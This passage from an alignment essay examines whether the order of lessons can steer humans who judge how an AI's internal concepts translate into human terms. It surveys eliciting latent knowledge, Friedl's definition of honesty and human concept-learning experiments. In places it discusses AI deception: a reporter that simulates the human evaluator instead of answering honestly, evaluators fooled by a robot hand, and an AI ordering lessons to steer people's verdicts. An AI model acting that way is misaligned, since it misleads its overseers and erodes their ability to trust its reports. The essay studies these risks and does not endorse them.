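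The mathematician Carl Wagner argues that the worry about order is unjustified. Building on earlier work by Hartry Field, he holds that two people have learned the same thing from an experience when it multiplies their odds by the same number, the Bayes factor, and not when it leaves them with the same probability. Suppose the learner starts with a 50% probability of tampering. The first footage takes her odds from 1:1 to 4:1, a factor of 4, and the second takes them from 4:1 to 3:7, a factor of 3/28. If she applies those factors in the opposite order, her odds go to 3:28 and then to 3:7, so her final probability is 30% either way. The exact condition under which order doesn't matter is easy to get wrong. According to Wagner's *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's "Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability"* (2021), Jeffrey's own account of successive updates contained a subtle error, which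 he knew how to correct but never discussed in print.

Marc Lange had defended Jeffrey's rule in a different way. As Cassell (2019) explains in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*, Lange accepts that the rule gives different results when the evidence comes in a different order, but denies that this is a defect, because reversing the evidence does not reverse the experiences behind it. The example supports him, because the footage can't provide the same experience in both orders. Footage that lowers someone's confidence in tampering from 80% to 30% must count against tampering by more than nine to one, while footage that lowers it from 50% to 30% need only count against tampering by about two to one.

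Both replies defend rationality well, but they help less against steering. They make order harmless only as long as the learner gives each lesson the weight it should have, after allowing for any overlap with earlier lessons. But a teacher can only swap two Bayes factors by swapping two lessons, and a person may give the same lesson less weight when it comes later.

This problem may be related to the problem of new concepts. In *Bayes rules all*, Gyenis (2014) argues that Jeffrey's rule is merely one type of Bayesian learning if we accept, for instance, that learning changes both which propositions a person considers and the probabilities they assign to them.

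### Using familiar cases to settle the translation

A more promising defence of the view relies less on how the learner updates and more on which cases she understands. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give a mathematical condition under which a limited set of cases leaves no ambiguity. They want to infer a person's values from her feedback when she may misunderstand what she sees. In an early experiment, for example, people watching a video rewarded a robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it. Anyone who knew what these people believed could have inferred that they wanted the hand to grasp the ball.

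The model represents each situation as a list of numbers that measure how strongly it has certain features. The person has a weight for each feature, and her rating is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. For example, a child called Alice rates four stories that differ in rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Her ratings are −3, 1, 0 and 4, and solving four equations gives her weights as −2, 2, 1 and −1. These weights can then be used to predict her rating of any other story. Lang and Forré prove that the feedback leaves no ambiguity if the feature list of every possible situation is a linear combination of the feature lists that the person believed she was rating. The cases have to be varied enough, but they need not include every possible situation.

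Their theorem is about values, but the same algebra applies to a simple kind of translation. Suppose the AI's net has two relevant features. The first, $x_1$, is 1 if the diamond is present and 0 if it isn't. The second, $x_2$, is 1 if the camera shows a diamond and 0 if it doesn't. A translation answers the question "Is the diamond in the room?" with $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where a value of 1 means yes and 0 means no.

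On an ordinary day with the diamond in place, both features are 1 and people know that the answer is yes, so $w_1 + w_2 = 1$. An ordinary day with an empty room gives $0 = 0$, which is no help. Two translations that always answer yes or no remain: $(w_1, w_2) = (1, 0)$, which reports the diamond, and $(0, 1)$, which reports the camera. A thousand more ordinary days would only repeat the same equation. Then comes a case of tampering that people understand, in which the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it. The answer is no, and the two informative cases together give

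$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} w_1 \\ w_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{so}\quad w_1 = 1,\; w_2 = 0.$$

One case that the learner understands is enough to determine the translation. A set of equations has the same solution in any order, so it doesn't matter when that case comes up. Order could matter only if the course ended before that case.

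People do have to understand the case. If the tampering fools them and they answer yes, the equations give $w_2 = 1$ and $w_1 = 0$, which is the translation they should have rejected. In a similar example from Lang and Forré, an evaluator misses a security vulnerability in computer code, so her ratings are compatible with a system that rewards vulnerabilities. Adding one piece of code in which she recognises the vulnerability removes the ambiguity, even with the misjudged piece still in the data, as long as whoever interprets her ratings knows what she believed about each piece.

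They first assume that someone knows which features the person uses, then relax this assumption. A different set of features also works if it can represent the same values and feedback and the data leave no ambiguity in it. They propose getting such features from large AI models, partly because researchers have already used sparse autoencoders to map language models' internal states linearly to features that people can interpret. They call the proposal preliminary and have not tested it.

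A real translation may not be linear, and settling it could then take far more cases. With twenty yes-or-no features, twenty suitable cases are enough to settle a linear translation. If the answer could depend on the features in any way, people would need to understand all $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ combinations.

The human simulator is a harder problem for this defence, and representing it requires a third feature. Let $x_3$ be 1 if the best-informed person available would believe that the diamond is present. In the tampering case that people understand, $x_3$ is 0, because they know the diamond has gone. The equations are now $w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$. They rule out the camera, but they allow both the direct translator, $(1,0,0)$, and the human simulator, $(0,0,1)$. More cases that people understand would not separate these two, just as the SmartVault's training labels did not,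 and nobody can correctly label the cases in which tampering fools everyone.

Prior knowledge can sometimes replace the missing cases. In another version of the story example, Lang and Forré assume that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree, so three ratings are enough to find all four of Alice's weights. In the vault, it would be enough to know that an answer about the diamond should not depend on anyone's beliefs, since this sets $w_3$ to zero. A human who had taken the course could supply that knowledge if she recognised $x_3$ as a variable about people, but she would have to find it among the variables of an alien net, using concepts the course taught her.

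## The view that no single verdict is correct, and the reply from narrow questions

A teacher can lead someone away from the right translation only if there is a right translation. If two equally careful people study the AI's net, make no mistakes, and still disagree about which variables mean "same diamond", perhaps neither is wrong. In that case, a teacher who chose the order of their lessons would have influenced their verdicts without misleading them.

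### Idealised judges who disagree

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, examines a similar difficulty for idealizing subjectivism, the ethical view that what is valuable for a person is whatever she would value after some idealising process, such as learning all the relevant facts and reflecting on them. On this view, her idealised attitudes *make* things valuable for her rather than detecting value that was already there. A good judge of the time is someone whose judgments match the actual time, but idealised attitudes have nothing comparable to match, so it is hard to say which idealising process is right.

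Carlsmith thinks the result may well depend on order. Two versions of the same person could learn the same facts, read the same novels and have the same experiences in a different order, and end up with very different values. He imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist who hears about it could think that it brainwashes its readers or that it shows them a better way of life. After reading it, she would be sure it had shown her a better way of life. Her approval wouldn't settle which view was right, because a process that brainwashed her into maximising paperclips could also leave her convinced that it had improved her values.

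She could pick the process she trusts now, but she may be torn about that too, and may be mistaken. If she instead asks which process she would pick once idealised, her reasoning is circular.

Carlsmith writes about values, but his argument also applies to translations if a translation is correct because taught humans approve it. If different courses would lead them to approve different translations, nothing else makes one of those translations the correct one. He also imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, which prefers a world of flickering mirrors to a world of happy puppies for reasons it can't explain to him. People who have not taken the course would face much the same problem with a taught human. They would have to decide whether she had understood something or gone wrong, and she could justify her verdict only in concepts they lack.

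This view doesn't imply that every verdict is acceptable. Carlsmith points out that hardly any of his idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, and people taught the AI's concepts might likewise reject most translations whichever learning path they followed.

Steering can still be harmful even if no single verdict is correct. When two readings of a will are equally defensible, the other heirs can still reasonably object if one heir chooses the judge. Carlsmith concludes that people can't forever try to approximate an idealised self and must sometimes create themselves by choosing. An AI that orders the lessons to produce a particular verdict makes one of those choices for them.

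### What people want from a concept

Careful people might extend a concept differently partly because they want different things from it. In the SmartVault training, people label whether the diamond is on the pedestal, not whether the plan was good, so that the reporter has to learn only their concepts and not their values. But when people meet a situation that their concepts don't fit, they change the concepts in ways that depend on their values. So someone who knew everything about people's present concepts might still be unable to predict how those concepts will change.

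Suppose the organisers of a paragliding event divide the pilots into licensed and unlicensed. Then an experienced pilot arrives from abroad without a local licence. The organisers know all the facts about her and still have to decide which group she belongs in. They might put her with the licensed pilots if they care mostly about accidents, and with the unlicensed if they care mostly about the law.

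In a stranger example, a surgical robot turns a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ looks healthy, but the dog starves because its body can no longer use ordinary food. If the robot did the same to a diamond, the owner wouldn't mind. Moving or rotating either one is harmless. A reporter trained only on ordinary dogs and diamonds would have to treat mirroring as relevant to "healthy dog" but not to "diamond in the vault", which seems to require information about what people value in dogs and diamonds.

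The example shows less than it seems to, because "Will the dog be able to digest its food?" is a neutral question with a definite answer, and anyone who asked it would learn what was wrong. The difficulty is thinking to ask it, especially for someone who has never heard of mirror-image molecules.

If values guide how people extend their concepts, lessons can influence a verdict by changing what the learner cares about. A course that opens with the net's impressive predictions may leave her wanting concepts that predict well. If it opens with people who lost heirlooms to thieves, she may want concepts that keep track of who took what. She could extend "same diamond" differently after each course without being wrong about the net.

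### Making the teacher's answers true

Another objection comes from logic, where a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation that specifies what its words refer to. On this view, training a reporter on people's answers means searching for an interpretation of the predictor's net that makes those answers true. There may be many such interpretations, and people intended only one. A reporter could connect "diamond" with the predictor's variables for eggs, if eggs happened to be present whenever people said a diamond was.

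Coincidences of this sort are a real problem when labels are few. As an invented example, take a net of $10^{13}$ variables, and suppose that each variable independently has a 50% chance of matching any given yes-or-no label. With 40 labels, about

$$\frac{10^{13}}{2^{40}} \approx 9$$

variables would match every label by luck. Sixty labels would almost certainly eliminate them. But a reporter could also test whether two variables are equal, and of the $5 \times 10^{25}$ possible pairs, about 43 million would still pass with 60 labels. A hundred labels would deal with those as well. Real variables are correlated, so it would take more labels than this, but more data and a preference for simple interpretations should remove most accidental matches.

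They would not remove a reporter that works out what the teacher would say and then builds an interpretation that makes it true. This is at least possible in principle, because Gödel's completeness theorem implies that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation. Such a reporter is honest only in the limited sense that it never contradicts its own interpretation of the net, and people would learn no more from it than from a human simulator. Speakers of two human languages can object to a bad translation between them, but the predictor provides no such check on the reporter.

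A taught human has studied the net, so she should notice if a translation confuses diamonds with eggs. But she can reinterpret her own words, as the learner who starts with patterns does with "the same diamond", so her approval is poor evidence that the translation has kept the old meaning.

One reply is that the history of a term helps to fix what it refers to. "Neptune" refers to Neptune partly because astronomers gave the planet that name in 1846 and later speakers passed it on. Researchers could try to track what each variable in the net responded to at each stage of training, starting when it first appeared. This might show that a variable stands for eggs. But if researchers already understand both the pattern variables and the history variables, it would not tell them which of the two "same diamond" should go with.

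### Whether a concept has a true boundary

Alignment researchers have also argued about whether a concept must have a correct answer for every case. Suppose a method takes any set of cases that people have labelled correctly and produces a reporter that never answers yes when the true answer is no, and correctly answers yes in at least one case that people couldn't label. One could add that case to the labelled set and run the method again. If every run adds another case, the process can end only when it has covered every case. A limited set of neutral labels would then have settled the concept even for situations that no labeller had imagined. The researchers who make this argument find that hard to believe, because extending a concept so far should require knowledge of people's values. They suspect that no such method can exist, but they have not proved it.

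Critics doubt that a reporter that can always learn to judge one more case correctly will eventually judge every case correctly. Suppose the question is whether an essay is about astrology, and each round teaches the reporter to ignore one more blank space at the end of an essay. The reporter would keep getting new cases right forever without learning anything more about astrology. Critics also object that repeated extrapolation can't extract more information than the original labels contained.

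The deeper disagreement is over whether every case has a true answer. The argument assumes that every case does, because otherwise it is unclear what it means to guarantee that the reporter never wrongly says yes. One critic considers this assumption decisive and thinks a concept can leave some cases open. If someone had taken the diamond apart molecule by molecule and put it back together, the reporter could answer "ambiguous", and a planner could still look for plans in which the diamond is clearly safe. Another critic objects that the argument starts with questions that have unambiguous answers but draws its surprising conclusion from questions that don't.

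The critics' view of concepts can be put in symbols. Let $f$ be a person's concept before the course, which says yes or no in some cases and is undefined in the rest. During the course she extends it to a function $g$ that covers more cases. Her extension respects the old concept if

$$g(x) = f(x) \quad \text{wherever } f(x) \text{ is defined.}$$

Two learners can both meet this condition and disagree about cases where $f$ is undefined, without either being mistaken about the old concept. If one says yes and the other says no about a case where $f$ is defined, exactly one of them is wrong.

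So there may be no single correct verdict on some translations, but others, such as the pattern translation of "same diamond", are plainly wrong. People who have never heard of the net already agree that a thief who leaves a perfect copy has taken the diamond.

### Where narrow questions draw the line

Narrow elicitation is limited to questions where $f$ is defined. Christiano and colleagues want answers to questions that are already meaningful to people and have a right answer that would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening in the world. For example, whether a thief took the stone out of the vault has an unambiguous answer no matter how anyone extends "same diamond".

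Christiano and colleagues care most about why things look normal. If a camera shows people living ordinary lives, the usual explanation is that they are living ordinary lives and the camera works. But the camera might be filming a moving picture, the people might be actors or automata, or tiny computers might be controlling their neurons. In each of these cases, the scene looks normal only because someone deliberately made it look that way. The reporter must let people tell the usual explanation from the others. It doesn't have to describe what actually happened, which may involve technology that nobody understands. Christiano and colleagues would even accept "it just happened by chance".

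Their example of a chair shows how this avoids arguments about identity. Suppose the AI describes the world as constantly changing fields, and someone asks whether this is the chair she sat on a minute ago. Ordinarily the reporter should say yes, even though the AI's own model may not treat the chair as one lasting object. But suppose someone replaced the whole chair within that minute, one tiny piece at a time, choosing matching pieces so that it looks the same. People could argue about whether it is still the same chair, and Christiano and colleagues don't much mind what the reporter calls it. But the reporter would be unambiguously wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

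The line is less clear when people have a bad theory. Suppose people think miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the AI knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, Christiano and colleagues would like the reporter to say miasma was present, because something real made the guests ill together and "miasma" is people's word for it. If someone instead poisoned each guest, the reporter should say there was no miasma, even though the pattern of illness is the same. But Christiano and colleagues would not count a miasma case as a compelling counterexample to a proposal, because the human theory is too poor to support unambiguous statements.

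They also imagine asking the AI to create a strawberry on a plate from scratch. The reporter doesn't need to say whether the result is a strawberry, since nobody has settled which patterns of atoms count. People can instead ask where it came from. An ordinary strawberry grew on a plant, which grew from a seed of an earlier plant, and the chain leads back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. If the AI assembled the strawberry by a process that people can't understand, the reporter may simply say so.

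How much the reporter has to explain depends on how much people already understand. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says 7 because tiny machines in his brain influenced a neuron. "Randomness" is an acceptable explanation, since people never had a better one. But if she asks him for the capital of France and a machine in his hollowed-out brain produces "Paris", it is wrong to say he learned the answer at school, because people have a model of how he knows capitals and the machine has replaced the process that model describes.

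A learner's verdict seems to fall between these two examples. People have a rough idea of what it means to approve a translation because one understands it, but they could hardly say why one lesson made a stronger impression on the learner than another. A teacher could use such influences without making any narrow answer false, which is partly why Christiano and colleagues treat subtle manipulation separately.

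### What goes unanswered

An AI that answers only narrow questions doesn't have to teach its concepts to the people asking, so it has no curriculum to choose for them. For example, it can say that a poisoner made the guests ill without explaining viruses.

The drawback is that people get no answers to questions that need new concepts, such as whether some alien form of life has moral value. Christiano and colleagues, who give this example, still think there is a good chance that narrow answers are enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If it becomes unclear whether people are alive, healthy and happy, something has already gone wrong, so the AI doesn't need to judge borderline cases. It has to keep people safe while they become wiser and work out the harder questions themselves.

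They sketch how this could guide an AI. A person considers possible people who could take over her decisions, usually versions of herself a day later. She asks narrow questions about what would happen to each, such as whether they would miss a meal, and picks the one she trusts most. That person picks the next, and so on through a long chain. The AI then chooses the action it predicts the last person would like. People late in the chain can judge things that the first person couldn't have asked about.

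But everyone in the chain has learned things in some order, so the problem Carlsmith describes comes back. Christiano and colleagues admit that small errors at each step could make the process go wrong. They reply that people run the same risk in ordinary life, where each day's choices affect who they will be tomorrow. If each daily handover had, to use an invented figure, a 1 in 1,000 chance of an irreversible mistake, the chance of getting through ten years without one would be only about 2.6%. The chances would be far better if later people could correct earlier mistakes.

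Narrow questions also leave the proposal to train a reporter dependent on the taught human's verdicts, because somebody still has to judge which of the predictor's variables correspond to "diamond". A narrow question has a right answer, but a learner's course may not lead her to it.

### A definition of honesty without a taught human

Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer without mentioning anyone's verdict. They use the same cause-and-effect diagrams as for training, called causal influence diagrams. One model, $\mathcal{M}^*$, describes the world as it is, and another, $\mathcal{M}^A$, describes what the AI believes. Let $Y$ be the variable that a question asks about, and let $\mathbf{pa}^D$ be what the AI observes when it answers. The answer $y$ is honest if, for every possible value $\hat{y}$,

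$$\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y=y \mid \mathbf{pa}^D) \;\ge\; \Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y=\hat{y} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D).$$

An honest answer is the AI's best guess, while a truthful answer gives the actual value of $Y$. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If they wrongly report a player offside and he repeats the call, he is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, honest answers are always truthful if the AI is capable enough and observes enough to identify the right answer.

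The definition doesn't rely on a taught human because it assumes no translation is necessary. $\mathcal{M}^*$ and $\mathcal{M}^A$ have the same variables, and each question clearly names one of them. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't address ontology mismatch, and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that doesn't correspond to anything in one's own model.

Applying the definition to the swapped diamond requires replacing $Y$ with $c(V)$, where $V$ stands for the AI's variables and $c$ is a translation. Suppose the AI is 99% sure that a machine swapped the stone. The honest answer to "Is it the same diamond?" is yes under the pattern translation and no under the history translation. The AI's beliefs are identical in both cases, so the definition doesn't determine which translation to use. If the developers ask a taught human to choose, the honesty of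 the answer depends on her verdict after all.

Even with shared variables, a best guess can depend on how the question divides up the possibilities. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 40% chance that the diamond is on the pedestal, 30% that it is elsewhere in the vault and 30% that someone has stolen it. The honest answer to "Where is the diamond?" is then "on the pedestal", but the honest answer to "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" is "no". Friedl and colleagues chose to define honesty for plain assertions, and an AI that reported its probabilities instead would avoid this problem.

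They also prove that, under certain assumptions, if an evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that performs optimally in all conditions will simulate the evaluator instead of answering honestly. A mistake means getting the value of a variable in $\mathcal{M}^*$ wrong. A taught human who believes that nobody touched the stone has made a mistake. It is less clear that she has made one if she knows about the swap and calls the new stone "the same diamond", because the theorem assumes that everybody means the same thing by the question.

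### What words should mean and what happened

Path dependence can therefore affect what a learner thinks a word should mean, or what she thinks happened. To find out which, one can ask both learners in the swapped-diamond example a question that avoids the disputed words, such as whether a machine took one stone off the pedestal and put down another. If both say yes, the order of the lessons has changed only how they use "same diamond". They can explain their usage to each other, and people can choose which usage the reporter adopts. If only one says yes, one of them is wrong about the world, unless the course has also changed what they mean by the plainer words.

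A difference about words can also lead to a false belief about what happened when someone else relies on the answer. The learner who started with patterns may know about the swap when she approves the translation. But the vault's owner hasn't taken the course, so when the reporter tells him that the stone on the pedestal is the same diamond, he will conclude that nobody has stolen it.

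## Whether people form different concepts when the order changes

The two learners who disagree about the swapped diamond are fictional, but psychologists have tested whether order affects the concepts real people form. Order often made a large difference, though the concepts tested were far simpler than an AI's. An ideal Bayesian who had every hypothesis in mind from the start would end up with the same concepts whatever the order.

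### The same six examples in two orders

Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2023), in *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, asked 570 people to work out how a "magic egg" changes a stick. The egg has stripes and spots, and the stick consists of segments. When the egg touches the stick, the number of segments changes by a hidden rule:

$$\text{new segments} = \text{stripes} \times \text{old segments} - \text{spots}.$$

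For example, an egg with two stripes and one spot turns three segments into five. Participants watched three collisions, wrote down their guess at the rule, and predicted the result for eight new pairs of egg and stick. They then watched three more collisions, with the first three still on the screen. After that, they wrote a new guess to cover all six and made the eight predictions again.

The first two experiments had 165 participants each. A simple-first group saw eggs with stripes but no spots, then eggs with both. A mixed-first group saw the same collisions with the two halves swapped. By the end, both groups had the same evidence in front of them, but 37.8% of the simple-first group wrote down the hidden rule, compared with only 6% of the mixed-first group. The simple-first group's predictions matched the rule 44.7% of the time, compared with 22.6% for the mixed-first group and about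 6% for guessing.

The same team replicated the result in a second experiment, which swapped the roles of stripes and spots. *Powering up causal generalization*, an earlier conference paper by Zhao, Bramley and Lucas (2022), covers only the first experiment, apparently with the same 165 people. It reports an even larger difference, with 39.3% of the simple-first group naming the rule and nobody in the mixed-first group doing so.

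People's answers halfway through suggest why. After three collisions, 89% of the mixed-first group had come up with a complicated explanation, such as one rule for eggs with more stripes than spots and another for eggs with more spots than stripes. They saw the easy examples next, but half of those with a complicated explanation kept it or made it more elaborate. Only 24.8% of the mixed-first group finished with the idea that one feature multiplies the segments. In the simple-first group, 40.2% had found that idea after seeing only the same three easy examples. Zhao and colleagues call this garden-pathing, after sentences whose first words lead readers to expect the wrong grammar.

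In the simple-first group, by contrast, 79% of the people who worked out in the first half that one feature multiplies went on to find the whole rule. Zhao, Lucas and Bramley conclude in a short summary of the work, *Bootstrapping compositional generalization with cache-and-reuse*, that choosing the right information is not enough to teach a complex concept.

### When the evidence fits two rules

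The mixed-first group missed a rule that it could have found. The learners in the diamond example have a different problem, because both translations fit everything the net predicts. A further group in these experiments was in a similar position. It first saw eggs with stripes and no spots, and then eggs with spots and exactly one stripe. Those six collisions fit the hidden rule, but they fit this one equally well:

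$$\text{new segments} = \text{stripes} \times (\text{old segments} - \text{spots}).$$

The two rules disagree only about eggs that have spots and more than one stripe, and this group never saw any. For an egg with two stripes and one spot, the rival rule gives four segments instead of five. If people treat their first idea as a finished part and attach the second to it, those who see stripes first should multiply and then subtract, while those who see spots first should arrive at the rival rule. The third and fourth experiments, with 120 people each, compared the two orders.

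| Order | People | Named the hidden rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes alone, then stripes and spots (simple-first) | 107 | 37.8% |
| Stripes and spots, then stripes alone (mixed-first) | 117 | 6% |
| Stripes alone, then spots with one stripe (stripes-first) | 220 | about 25% |
| Spots with one stripe, then stripes alone (spots-first) | 126 | 8.7% |

As the theory predicts, 26 people in the stripes-first group named the hidden rule in the first two experiments, and one named the rival. Seeing spots first greatly reduced the share who named the hidden rule, but only five people in that group named the rival. Zhao and colleagues think people already prefer to combine ideas by adding and subtracting, and that this preference can override the effect of the order of the evidence.

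Their comparison overstates this preference. They compare the five people with the 16.7% who named the hidden rule, but that percentage seems to be the share among all 240 participants in the two experiments. In the spots-first group, 11 people (8.7%) named it. Eleven to five is a much weaker preference than 26 to one, and the numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. So the order clearly changed how many people reached one reading of ambiguous evidence, but it did not reliably lead them to the other.

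### A learner that stores what worked

Zhao and colleagues built a computer model of this kind of learning. It represents each concept as a small program built from a library of parts. At the start, the library contains only the numbers of stripes, spots and segments, the integers from 0 to 3, and the operations of addition, subtraction and multiplication.

When the first three examples arrive, the model searches for programs that reproduce them. If it finds any, it stores up to three of them in the library, along with their parts. When the next three examples arrive, it searches again for a program that fits all six, and it can now use anything in the library as a single part of that program.

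Whether the model builds something new or reuses an old program depends on what is in the library. Let $|C|$ be the number of stored entries, counting repeats, $N$ the number of different ones, and $M_z$ the number of copies of program $z$. The settings $\alpha_0$ and $d$ control how readily the model reuses things. Then

$$P(\text{build}) = \frac{\alpha_0 + Nd}{\alpha_0 + |C|}, \qquad P(z \mid \text{reuse}) = \frac{M_z - d}{|C| - Nd}.$$

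An example with invented figures shows how much difference storage makes. Suppose $\alpha_0 = 1$ and $d = 0.2$, the library has ten entries of five kinds, and four of the ten entries are copies of "stripes × segments". The model then builds something new about 18% of the time and reuses an entry the other 82%. It picks "stripes × segments" in 42% of those reuses, so it gets that program in one step about 35% of the time. A learner without storage who randomly picked one of the three operations and then two of the seven basic quantities would build the same program about 1.4% of the time.

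Storage matters because the search is shallow. In the version that fits people best, the model is about 400 times as likely to try programs with one new layer as programs with two. A simple-first learner needs one layer to find "stripes × segments" and, once that is in the library, one more to subtract the spots. A mixed-first learner needs both layers at once and usually finds nothing. Both start with the same library and search the same way, but the first lesson changes which concepts they can find in the second.

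The competing models have no such library. The strongest builds programs from the same basic parts but can't store them. It generates 100,000 rules and keeps those that fit all the examples, so it finds the hidden rule in either order and predicts that the mixed-first group would do far better than it did. Given the ambiguous examples, it assigns the rival rule the same probability as the hidden one, but hardly anybody in the stripes-first group chose the rival rule.

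The table compares how well the models predicted people's answers. Each model's score is its total improvement in log-likelihood over random guessing across all 9,120 predictions, and higher is better.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Stores concepts and rereads the examples in the opposite order | 6,639 |
| Stores concepts | 5,832 |
| Builds rules from fixed parts | 4,459 |
| Gaussian process regression (flexible curve-fitting) | 2,165 |
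| Judges by similarity to earlier examples | 1,938 |
| Linear regression | 489 |

The text and the table in the supplement to *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* give different counts of how many participants each model fits best. But by either count, one of the two models with storage best fits more than half of the participants.

This is good evidence that people reuse their earlier ideas, but it doesn't show that reuse explains the whole effect of order. Everyone had to write down a guess halfway through, and people may be reluctant to abandon a guess they have written down. The mixed-first group also found the task harder, so some may have given up.

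### How certain people felt

If a bad order left people feeling unsure, teachers could use their doubts as a warning. The supplement to *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* gives mixed support for this. Low certainty did go with poor learning in the mixed-first group, which was the least certain throughout and rated the difficulty of the two experiments at 7.8 and 8.5 out of 10, compared with 6.4 and 6.8 for the simple-first group.

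Changes in certainty were a worse guide. The simple-first group, which found the rule most often, became less certain in the second half. The stripes-first group became more certain, although nothing it had seen showed how to combine the two ideas. A learner who gives her verdict once her confidence has risen could likewise be sure of a reading that the evidence doesn't favour.

People may also fail to notice that order has affected them. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025), participants worked with an AI model and saw its mistakes at different points in the session. Seeing the mistakes early seemed to have a small effect on participants' performance, but all the groups gave the model similar ratings for accuracy and trustworthiness. The study is about judging a system rather than forming a concept, so it is only indirect evidence.

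### Pirates and bugs

Order also matters outside arithmetic puzzles. In *Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization*, Dekker, Otto and Summerfield (2022) had people drag a pirate to a hidden spot on the screen. A coloured shape indicated where the spot was. In one version, the colour determined how far left or right it was and the shape determined how far up or down, but nobody explained this. Five colours and five shapes made 25 combinations. In each of 14 rounds, people practised on nine of them and then had to work out the other 16 without feedback.

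Their second experiment tested the effect of order alone. Everyone practised on one complete row and one complete column of the grid. One group saw all of the row and then all of the column, or the reverse, while another saw them shuffled together. In the second half of the experiment, 47 of 58 people in the separated group could place the new combinations better than chance, compared with 36 of 60 in the shuffled group. With a circular layout instead of a grid, the figures were 57 of 62 and 48 of 60, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.06). But on a finer measure of how accurately people placed the pirate, the separated group did better in both layouts.

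Dekker and colleagues think separation helps people notice that one feature controls one direction, because the connection is easy to see when only the colour changes and the target moves only sideways. Their result shows that an order effect can last through many rounds of practice, at least if people keep practising in the worse order. They analysed only the 242 of 301 people who had learned the practice items well enough, so the groups may not be fully comparable if one order made more people fail at that stage.

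People's prior ideas also mattered. Before the task, many people arranged the coloured shapes in a grid when asked to sort them by similarity, and these people later did better with the grid layout. Order still made a difference within this group.

In a newer preprint, *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied when people saw exceptions to a rule. They taught 207 people to sort eight cartoon bugs into good and bad. A single feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six of the bugs, and the other two were exceptions. Over 240 trials, every group saw each bug equally often. One group saw the exceptions at a constant rate, another saw them more and more often, and a third less and less often.

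| Exceptions during training | Learned the rule and its exceptions | Used only the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Few at first, then more | 65.3% | 22.2% |
| Constant | 44.4% | 30.2% |
| Many at first, then fewer | 19.4% | 56.9% |

Some of this gap may be due to recency. In the last 48 trials before the test, half of the bugs the first group saw were exceptions, while the last group saw none. People in the last group who had learned the exceptions may have forgotten them or assumed they no longer applied.

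### When an early simple rule gets in the way

In the experiments with eggs, pirates and bugs, people did better when they could learn one simple thing first. But starting with the simplest idea may not always be best. In *Incremental Hypothesis Revision in Causal Reasoning Across Development*, Gelpi, Prystawski and colleagues (2020) found a case in which people seem to have got stuck on a simple early rule.

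In one experiment, 90 adults saw a machine that only some blocks activated. The first seven blocks fitted a simple rule, such as "blue blocks work", and the last three broke it. For half of the adults, the true rule was a more complicated version of the simple one: blue blocks work unless they have a circle, and red blocks work unless they have a square. For the other half, colour was irrelevant, and a block worked if it had a circle or a square but not both.

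The second true rule is shorter, and an ideal Bayesian model was almost certain of it after all ten blocks, but adults did worse with it. Their choices looked most like those of someone still using the colour rule, even though all ten blocks were on the screen and that rule got three of them wrong.

Gelpi and colleagues explain this by supposing that adults make small changes to their current rule and keep those that help. The rule "blue" classifies seven blocks correctly. If the true rule builds on colour, adding "and no circle" raises this to nine, and another change leads to the true rule. If colour is irrelevant, no single change improves on "blue", so people would have to accept a worse rule for a while or start again.

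The experiment had no group that saw the three awkward blocks first, so it can't show how much of the difficulty came from order. People might also have relied on colour whatever the order, because it was the most conspicuous feature. Preliminary results from 90 children aged four to six showed no such difference between the two true rules, though the children were less accurate overall.

A simple first lesson may therefore help if the final concept contains it and hurt if it doesn't. "Stripes × segments" is part of the egg rule, but "blue" is not part of "a circle or a square but not both". In the diamond example, starting with patterns might help a learner if the right concept includes sameness of pattern, but hold her back if she has to drop that idea and start from histories. Someone planning her course would need to know which is true before choosing the first lesson.

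### Whether later lessons can undo the effect

A temporary order effect would matter much less, because people could correct it before anyone asked for their judgment. The egg experiments suggest that adding the missing evidence alone helps only a little. After the mixed-first group got the easy examples and could scroll back through all six, its predictions improved only modestly. The storage model fits people's responses best when it also processes the examples in the opposite order, so some participants probably did reconsider the examples, but most of them still missed the rule.

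Rubruck and colleagues have more encouraging evidence, but the most direct evidence comes from neural networks. They trained one small network on each participant's exact sequence of bugs, and the networks showed similar effects of order. They then gave every network another 48 trials with the exceptions at the constant rate. This removed the disadvantage of seeing most of the exceptions early, while nearly two thirds of the advantage from seeing them late remained. No human participant got the extra trials, so nobody knows whether people would recover in the same way.

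They also ran a second study, with 1,027 people, on whether a good later course can overcome a habit from an earlier one. Participants first learned to sort a different set of bugs, either by one feature or by a combination of two. They then moved on to the task with exceptions. By the last part of training, these shares had learned the rule and its exceptions:

| Earlier task | Constant exceptions | Exceptions introduced gradually |
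|---|---|---|
| One feature | 41.7% | 78.8% |
| Two features | 51.4% | 73.4% |

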